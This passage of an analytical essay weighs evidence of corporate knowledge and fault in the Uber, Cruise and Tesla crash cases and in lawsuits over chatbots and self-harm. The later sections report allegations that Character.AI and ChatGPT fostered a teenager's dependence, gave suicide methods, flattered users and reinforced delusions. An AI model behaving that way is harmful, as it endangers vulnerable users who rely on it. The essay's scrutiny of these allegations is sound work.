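| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
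| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

Two design choices explain most of the entries in this table. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous locations, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new and often stationary object. The software also made no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross outside a crosswalk.

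A third choice determined how the car responded in the last 1.2 seconds. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that, it slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Its record gives that fear some support, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the Uber from behind.

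The one-second delay probably mattered least of the three choices, although it sounds the worst. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the Board's figures, braking within that limit as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to about 35. By then the system had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising the danger. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

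The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. In the simulations, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although they assumed perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together. The precaution was therefore workable, but it is unclear how long it would have taken to implement before the crash.

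### What Uber knew before the crash

Uber's training course is the best evidence that the company could foresee this kind of crash. The course existed before anyone died, so this evidence does not depend on hindsight. Operators practised on a closed track with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Uber was preparing its staff for a hazard that its software could not anticipate.

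Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained nine. In September and October 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, and having one operator per car let the company run more cars. Supervisors seldom looked at footage from the cameras facing the operators unless somebody had reported a problem. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

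One piece of evidence came from The Information rather than the Board. It reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing programme, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were often in accidents and recommended a smaller fleet with two people in each car. An overruled recommendation to delay is usually the most telling kind of document, and Miller's email resembles one, but five days is too short to show that anyone overruled it. An executive might not have dealt with it yet.

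The operator told the Board that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. But records that Tempe police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet's log showed no interaction at the time. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the Board, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

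### One probable cause and 24 sources of risk

The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the *probable cause*. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

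A probable cause describes how a crash happened, so listing the operator first and the company second does not rank their blame. The Board called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. If distraction is the normal result of asking one person to watch a reliable machine for hours, it counts against the organisation that designed the job as well as the person who did it.

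The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further in a separate statement, writing that the crash "was not an accident" but was "predictable and avoidable". In legal terms, that is close to calling it foreseeable. But Landsberg didn't say who should have foreseen it, and he criticised the operator as well as Uber, Herzberg and the federal car-safety regulator.

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, reanalysed the public investigation files and identified 24 sources of risk in five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew and could know) and cultural. The list is useful to a company that wants to avoid a similar crash, since fixing any one source might help. It is much less useful for grading fault, because only people can knowingly ignore a warning. An investigator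 who stops at the 24 sources may never ask which manager decided to remove the second operator and what that manager expected to happen.

### Who faced charges over Herzberg's death

Arizona prosecutors had a different task, and they charged only the operator. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the local office, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The Board published its findings about Uber's safety culture in November 2019, and KPBS (2019) reported that month that the car had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. Prosecutors may have known some of this when they cleared Uber, but the fullest account of the company's failings did not yet exist.

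A grand jury indicted the operator in 2020 for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is the lesser offence, but it requires a higher degree of fault. Arizona defines it as *recklessly* exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whereas negligent homicide requires a death but only criminal negligence. Plea bargains often produce such mismatches because the two sides negotiate mainly over the sentence, so the offence she admitted is a poor guide to her state of mind.

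No civil jury judged Uber either, because it settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. The Board's evidence would have easily supported a finding of negligence, since the company expected jaywalkers, had caught operators using phones, and had removed a safeguard. Recklessness is harder to establish, because the Board did not identify an executive who understood how dangerous this combination was. It had no reason to look for one, because it could recommend a safety management system without knowing what any executive had believed.

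### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise case raises two questions about fault, one about the crash and one about what the company told regulators afterwards. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

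The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The police considered the driver of the Nissan, who fled, most at fault. They also cited the pedestrian, who had entered the crossing against a red light. Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one. The company said this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

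Cruise's fault for the crash therefore depends mostly on the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's account does not show that anyone at Cruise knew beforehand that a car might pull over with a person trapped beneath it. But the law firm did not examine the vehicles' safety, so this is weak evidence that nobody knew. An investigator would want to know whether Cruise had ever tested for a person under the car.

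The following afternoon, engineers showed senior leaders what had happened, and the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. The cars kept running in San Francisco until California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. If a second person had been dragged in those three weeks, the minutes of that meeting would have been strong evidence of knowing deployment. Cruise would have had to argue that one such event in five million miles was a risk worth taking while its engineers worked on a fix.

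### What Cruise told its regulators

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, which let it reconstruct 3 October almost hour by hour.

| Time on 3 October | What people at Cruise knew or did | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posted that the car had moved again, apparently with the pedestrian beneath it, in a channel with 77 employees | Nothing |
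| 6:00 to 7:30 a.m. | More than 100 staff joined a meeting that discussed the dragging; senior leaders kept the existing press statement | Reporters continued to hear that the car had stopped immediately |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff preparing to brief the federal regulator discussed the dragging, and notes record a senior lawyer's view of it as the "biggest issue candidly" | Nothing |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff tried to play the full video to the federal regulator and did not mention the dragging | A poor connection hid that part of the video |
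| 11:30 a.m. | Staff briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles in the same way | The department said it never saw the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sent the full video to the federal regulator | The regulator could see the dragging |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise filed a written report to the same regulator | The report omitted the dragging |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can order recalls and requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed a second report on 10 October, claiming there were no updates. It did not mention in its reports that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward until the third, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

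Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer questions, but when the connection failed, nobody explained what the video should have shown. The strongest support for this account is that NHTSA had the full video that afternoon, 57 minutes before it received the report that left out the dragging. Someone trying to hide the dragging would probably not have sent a recording of it first. Cruise also showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that day and discussed the dragging with them.

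Other evidence in the same file supports the opposite conclusion. After the NHTSA meeting, staff marked the question about the car's second movement "not discussed" in their notes, and a company lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. They therefore knew that the regulator had missed the second movement. One interviewee recalled hearing that an employee at the California meeting had said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after a meeting does not prove an intention to deceive before it. That is correct, but someone who is relieved that a regulator has missed a fact knows that the fact matters, and must then choose whether to correct the mistake.

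The written report, which left out the dragging, is the clearest example of divided knowledge. A paralegal drafted it and said he had not known about the dragging. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel, who had been at the morning meeting where staff discussed the dragging at length. Nobody asked whether the report should mention it. Given only what the paralegal knew, the omission was an innocent mistake, but given what the lawyer knew, it was at best a serious lapse.

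### The criminal charge over the report

Prosecutors reached a harsher result ten months after the law firm's review. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in November 2024 that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations and set up a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the terms. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million in September for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

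The two results do not directly contradict each other. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, which is weaker than finding that nobody had one. The firm was working for the companies being investigated, relied mainly on their staff's recollections and documents, and interviewed no regulators. It also focused largely on the meetings, where the failed video was a possible innocent explanation. The prosecutors' charge concerned an omission from the written report, which a bad connection could not explain. The charge also covers an intention to *influence* an investigation, and a company can try to influence one with a favourable account even if the full story is available elsewhere.

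Cruise's admission of intent deserves more weight than the law firm's conclusion that there was no proof of it, because Cruise made the admission against its own interest. Still, companies sometimes accept such agreements to end uncertainty. No jury tested the evidence of intent, and the announcement didn't identify any employee who had that intent. Prosecutors also credited Cruise for making the law firm's findings public and for sharing some privileged documents, so the firm's review contributed to the agreement.

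Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, thinks the behaviour it condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than what happens at most large ones. He may well be right, which could explain why so many people saw nothing wrong with staying silent. But it's a poor excuse for a company that runs two-tonne vehicles under a permit, especially as a written rule set out what the crash report had to contain.

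### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial.

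On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury returned the first verdict in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reported. Tesla's share came to about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer a few months earlier.

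The percentages divide responsibility for the losses and do not measure how bad each side's conduct was. McGee received the larger share for negligence, while Tesla received half as much. But the jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. A company can therefore bear a smaller share of responsibility for a crash than the driver even when its conduct was worse.

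### Warnings that reached Tesla before the crash

To justify punitive damages, the plaintiffs had to show that Tesla knew drivers would misuse Autopilot in this way. The NTSB had supplied some of the best evidence. After investigating a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, it concluded that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation. In September 2017, 19 months before the Key Largo crash, it asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention. In February 2020 the Board's chairman complained that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

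The law that keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits did not prevent this use, because it applies only to suits over the events a report describes, and the Williston report does not describe the Key Largo crash. An investigation that assigns no blame for one crash can therefore be used in a trial over a later crash to prove that the company had notice of the danger. This may make companies a little more guarded with the Board, but a recommendation would be almost useless if a company could ignore it without consequence.

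The recommendation describes the danger precisely, names a precaution, and has a date and an addressee, so it shows when Tesla was warned and answers much of the question of what precautions were available. It does not prove that the car was defective. Tesla was free to disagree with it, and the car did require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A reply explaining why the proposed precautions would not work might have helped Tesla at trial.

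The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. The name is relevant to whether the failure was a deliberate choice, because marketing that encourages overreliance makes driver inattention more foreseeable. It is weaker evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed about the risk, since marketing staff usually choose product names.

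### The missing crash data

The two sides also fought over data recorded during the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had asked for detailed data from the car's Autopilot computer and that Tesla had said it did not have the data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along, but denied having hidden the data on purpose.

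The data gave the plaintiffs a record of what the car had detected before the impact, which bears on whether Autopilot was defective. The dispute over the data also gave jurors a reason to distrust Tesla, and a jury could reasonably believe its witnesses less on other points as a result. But that distrust is not evidence of what Tesla knew about inattentive drivers before the crash.

### Tesla's defence and the appeal

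Tesla argued throughout that McGee alone was to blame. McGee admitted he was wrong to look for his phone, and Tesla pointed out that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In its post-trial motions, Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. It also argued that punitive damages should be zero because it had shown no reckless disregard for human life.

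Tesla's strongest argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. He was doing more than failing to supervise the system, so a better attention monitor might not have saved anyone. Tesla's general argument that the driver was at fault is weaker, because Tesla sold a system that needed a human to watch it, and the Tempe and Williston investigations had both found that people are bad at this. McGee made the kind of mistake that the 2017 recommendations described. His fault can reduce Tesla's share of the damages, but it does not make the danger less foreseeable.

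In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A judge making that decision asks only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence, so her refusal does not mean that she would have reached it herself.

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief urging the court to vacate the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and consider the punitive award excessive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla the same day. Electrek, a news site, reported that Florida's attorney general made arguments that overlap with those behind a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems. The bill had died in committee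 in March. The Chamber listed the appeal as still pending that summer.

The grounds of the eventual decision will matter more to an investigator than the sum. If the court reduces the punitive award only because it is too large, the finding of gross fault stands. If it holds that no reasonable jury could have found reckless disregard, Tesla would face only ordinary liability for a defective product or an inadequate warning. The Chamber's argument about standard features could also defeat that liability, although the tugboat's owner was held liable in 1932 despite following common practice.

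### Which evidence moved the findings

| Conduct | Finding | Evidence that raised the degree of fault | Evidence that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's testing | Contributed to the crash, according to the NTSB; no criminal charge | Jaywalking drills, earlier phone violations, removal of the second operator | The operator's streaming; technical reasons for switching off Volvo's brakes |
| Cruise's dragging of the pedestrian | A defect, followed by a recall of 950 vehicles | None from before the crash | The Nissan hit her first; no known earlier case |
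| Cruise's report to NHTSA | Admitted charge of intent to influence an investigation | Messages and meeting notes from the same morning | The full video, sent within hours |
| Tesla's release of Autopilot | 33% responsible, with punitive damages; under appeal | The 2017 recommendations, the product's name | The driver's admission and his foot on the accelerator |

The only admission of intent in these cases was about a crash report, for which Cruise paid $500,000. Nobody found that Cruise had meant to hurt the pedestrian or had known that its car might drag her. The messages that exposed the omission from the report were all sent in the hours after the crash, so they could be evidence of greater fault in the reporting but not in the dragging.

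A distracted driver reduced the company's legal exposure in both the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, but much more in Tempe, where the operator became the only defendant. The Miami jury in the Key Largo case had to consider McGee and Tesla together and could find both at fault. This difference comes more from the type of case than from the facts. A prosecutor chooses whom to charge and must prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil jury can split responsibility in any proportion.

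The evidence against Uber looks stronger than the evidence against Tesla. Uber employed the distracted operator, had a camera pointed at her, had caught others doing the same thing, and had recently removed the colleague who might have noticed. Tesla had millions of customers and no supervisor in their cars. Yet a jury ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages, while Uber settled early and was not criminally charged. The lack of a recklessness finding against Uber is therefore very weak evidence that it took more care than Tesla.

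## Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

In most lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm, the main document is still the *complaint*, in which the people suing set out what they believe happened. Crash investigators could work from sensor logs and company messages, but these families have to allege what a company knew before they have seen most of its files. The company can respond with a *motion to dismiss*, which argues that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true, or with an *answer* that disputes the facts. Nobody has yet proved the allegations below at trial, and the companies dispute many of them.

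### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and other people. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

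The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it proceed in her *Order* (2025). A judge deciding such a motion must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence for those allegations.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty to stop him from harming himself. In Florida, a defendant can take on such a duty by having custody and control of a person, as a hospital does with a patient, but Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for others and who can control that risk. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app, and that they could control it.

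She relied on Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. The founders had worked as engineers at Google on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. Garcia alleges that they asked to release it in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

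Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* explains that Florida courts set a low threshold for finding a duty. The allegation that employees were concerned about people reading too much into a chatbot's words is much stronger evidence of a duty than of knowing deployment. A founder could have accepted that concern without realising that a child might become dependent on a character and harm himself. Garcia's allegations about precautions are more specific. She alleges that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users filter out indecent content, and was rated for children of 12 and over until August 2024.

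Google's own caution in 2021 became an allegation against it. Garcia can argue that when Google supplied Character Technologies with computing services in 2023, it already knew a similar model was risky. Google could reply that it had judged only its own product, and that Character Technologies was responsible for judging the later one.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress, the claim that most plainly required a guilty state of mind, requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless. Conway dismissed it on other grounds. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. The dismissal therefore isn't evidence that the companies acted innocently.

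Garcia and the companies later settled, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless or reckless. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins for plaintiffs in addiction lawsuits generally might offer "false hope." The settlement also leaves that prediction untested.

### The Raine family's two complaints

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model to market without adequate testing. Fortune (2025) reported that they also alleged OpenAI's systems had detected how serious Adam's conversations were but had not ended them.

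In October the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam died (Edelson PC, *First Amended Complaint*). The lawyers' one-page summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a change of theory from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the change could raise the damages.

The complaint makes a weaker accusation than the summary. Its seven claims are for strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and the losses Adam himself suffered, and none of them is an intentional tort. OpenAI's state of mind matters mainly for punitive damages, where the family alleges that the company acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. That is much closer to recklessness than to intent. TIME similarly described the family's task as proving that OpenAI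 was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". Proof of that would show that OpenAI acted deliberately and had a commercial motive. "Intentional" is accurate if it describes the decision to change the rules, but OpenAI could have made that decision without anyone there realising that a user might die as a result.

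The family would also find it difficult to prove intent through substantial certainty. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and gone on to die. That estimate came five months after Adam's death, and it counts everyone who talked to the chatbot, including people it didn't harm and people it helped. ChatGPT's users are also not the small, local class of people that the Restatement's commentary describes. Recklessness is probably the most the family can prove.

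### What the evidence in Raine could prove

The main evidence in the amended complaint concerns the rules, the testing before launch, the messages OpenAI's software flagged, and a statement OpenAI published after Adam's death. If true, the allegations support some of the four parts of the test for knowing deployment much more strongly than others.

| Alleged evidence | Arrival | Understanding | Precaution | Choice |
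|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes to the rules | Unclear without the drafts | Unclear without the drafts | Strong, if the old rule was safer | Strong |
| Shortened testing | Depends on what staff warned about | Depends on what Altman read | Strong | Strong |
| Flagged messages | Strong | Weak unless a person saw them | Strong | Weak |
| Statement about long conversations | Strong, but undated | Strong, but undated | Moderate | Depends on the date |

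According to the complaint, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to help people in distress "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

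If the 2022 rule was a safeguard, OpenAI chose to remove it, but it had a respectable reason, since a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person with no help. The rule, as quoted in the complaint, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, but the family treats it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who tells a chatbot that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for content the rule covers.

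The most useful evidence would be the drafts of the new rules and the messages about them, because the published text cannot settle why the rules changed. If the drafters consulted clinicians and discussed what happens when someone in crisis gets a refusal, the change looks like an honest attempt to help. If they discussed only how long users stayed in conversations, the family's account becomes much more believable.

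The February rules also barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If it did what the family alleges, it broke OpenAI's written instructions, which suggests that OpenAI failed to control the product rather than designed it to behave that way. The family replies that the instructions conflicted, because ChatGPT had to assume good intentions and stay in the conversation while avoiding any help with self-harm. Such a conflict is good evidence of careless drafting, but it would be evidence of recklessness only if somebody at OpenAI had noticed it and left it in place.

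The February change also cannot have caused the answers about suicide methods that, the family alleges, ChatGPT was already giving Adam by January. It could have made later answers worse. The family points out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but a boy in deepening distress might have used the chatbot more under the old rules too. A rule's publication date does not show when, or how well, OpenAI trained the model to follow it.

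The family alleges that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that staff asked for more time and Altman personally overruled them. This may be the most important allegation in the complaint because it describes an overruled recommendation to delay.

The value of this evidence depends on what the staff were worried about. The complaint quotes an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team, which it says evaluates catastrophic risks, that the testing was "squeezed". A team testing whether the model would help with weapons might never have discovered how it treats a suicidal teenager after hundreds of messages. If nobody who asked for a delay mentioned emotional dependence or self-harm, Altman accepted less testing but did not knowingly accept this danger. The family's account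 also comes partly from press reports and former employees, so investigators need the original internal messages to check it.

Seven other lawsuits, filed in November 2025, allege more specifically that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them) and psychologically manipulative, Fortune reported. Such a warning, if dated before 13 May 2024 and addressed to someone who could stop the launch, would supply much of what the Raine family's evidence lacks.

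Later tests suggest that OpenAI might have found a weakness in GPT-4o before launch by testing more of its longer conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for GPT-5 alongside some for GPT-4o. On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single question but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before the launch. If so, that is good evidence of negligence, because people ordinarily use chatbots for conversations and OpenAI could have tested some. But the 2025 result does not show that anyone knew of the weakness in 2024.

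OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages automatically, and the family alleges it flagged 377 of them for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

These numbers show that information about Adam reached OpenAI's computers, but not that anyone there understood it. If no employee saw the flags, OpenAI's position resembles that of the hospital whose manager never opened the test report. The volume of messages could also be an innocent reason why nobody looked. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If one in 1,000 of them sent one flagged message a week (an invented rate), staff would have more than 900,000 messages to read each week.

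The flags are much better evidence about precautions, because software could have acted on them without an employee's involvement. The family points out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. Refusing a request for a book is easier than responding well to a person in crisis, but OpenAI had the scores and could have made a run of high scores trigger a stronger response. Failing to connect the scores to ChatGPT's responses looks negligent. It was a knowing choice only if someone proposed the connection and a manager declined. The software also seems to have made serious mistakes. The family alleges that it scored the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the night he died, at 0% for self-harm risk.

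On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. It wrote that it had learned this "over time" but did not say when, and that date matters most in judging whether it acted knowingly. If OpenAI knew before the launch, it released the model knowingly. If it found out in early 2025, the launch was not a knowing deployment, but keeping the model available afterwards may have been. If it found out in June, it did not know while Adam was alive.

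The family pleads the first two possibilities as alternatives, which is sensible at this stage. They also call the company's emphasis on long conversations a "distraction" from its decision to drop the old refusal rule, and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. A jury could accept both explanations, but the problem with long conversations is a defect that OpenAI may have been slow to discover, whereas it chose to drop the rule.

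### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. He had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

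OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually judge OpenAI's claim for themselves.

Causation and fault are separate questions. A jury could find that OpenAI had knowingly released a dangerous product and still decide that Adam would have died even without it. If OpenAI won on that ground, an investigator should not record the verdict as a finding that the company took reasonable care.

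The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was indifferent to suicidal users. But they also mean that ChatGPT responded to Adam as someone in danger more than 100 times, and the conversations continued. The family's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT does not contradict OpenAI's figure, since a referral to a helpline may itself mention suicide. The order of the messages is more informative than either total, because a referral followed by dangerous advice is a failure regardless of how many other referrals there were.

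OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by TechSpot. Under its terms of use, users may not seek advice about self-harm and should not rely on the output as their only source of truth.

OpenAI's claim that this use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of its answer. The company had written rules for such conversations, ran software to detect them and prohibited them in its terms, so it plainly expected some to occur. It can argue more convincingly that nobody could have foreseen how badly the model would respond after months of messages. The terms may help OpenAI argue that Adam shared responsibility, much as Tesla argued that its driver did. But they do little to protect a 16-year-old in crisis, who is unlikely to read them.

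OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the families' lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the attacker to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The flag would be evidence of notice. Unlike the scores on Adam's messages, it could also be evidence of actual knowledge if an employee reviewed it.

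### The coordinated California cases

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about harming themselves. The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, and a San Francisco court now handles them together, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*.

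Coordinating the cases matters for evidence of the company's knowledge because many plaintiffs need the same documents. An email about GPT-4o's launch could help every plaintiff suing over that model show what OpenAI knew. It could not show that the model caused a particular death, so one plaintiff could win and another lose with the same evidence about the launch.

Lawyers in these cases often use the language of negligence and intent in the same sentence. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that his injuries were the "foreseeable consequence" of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". This amounts to an allegation of negligence, because he claims that OpenAI intended the decision and could have foreseen the harm. But Irwin also alleges that OpenAI and Altman designed ChatGPT "knowing the product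 would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". That allegation of actual knowledge needs a document or a witness to support it.

*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes four cases that use the doctrine of *negligence per se*, which lets a plaintiff use a defendant's breach of a safety statute to prove negligence. All four rely on a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, and one also relies on the manslaughter statute. If the courts strictly apply the first statute's requirement of deliberate conduct, the plaintiffs will have to prove more than they would in an ordinary negligence claim. The risk may be worth taking, because the claim puts an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing before a jury without a prosecutor.

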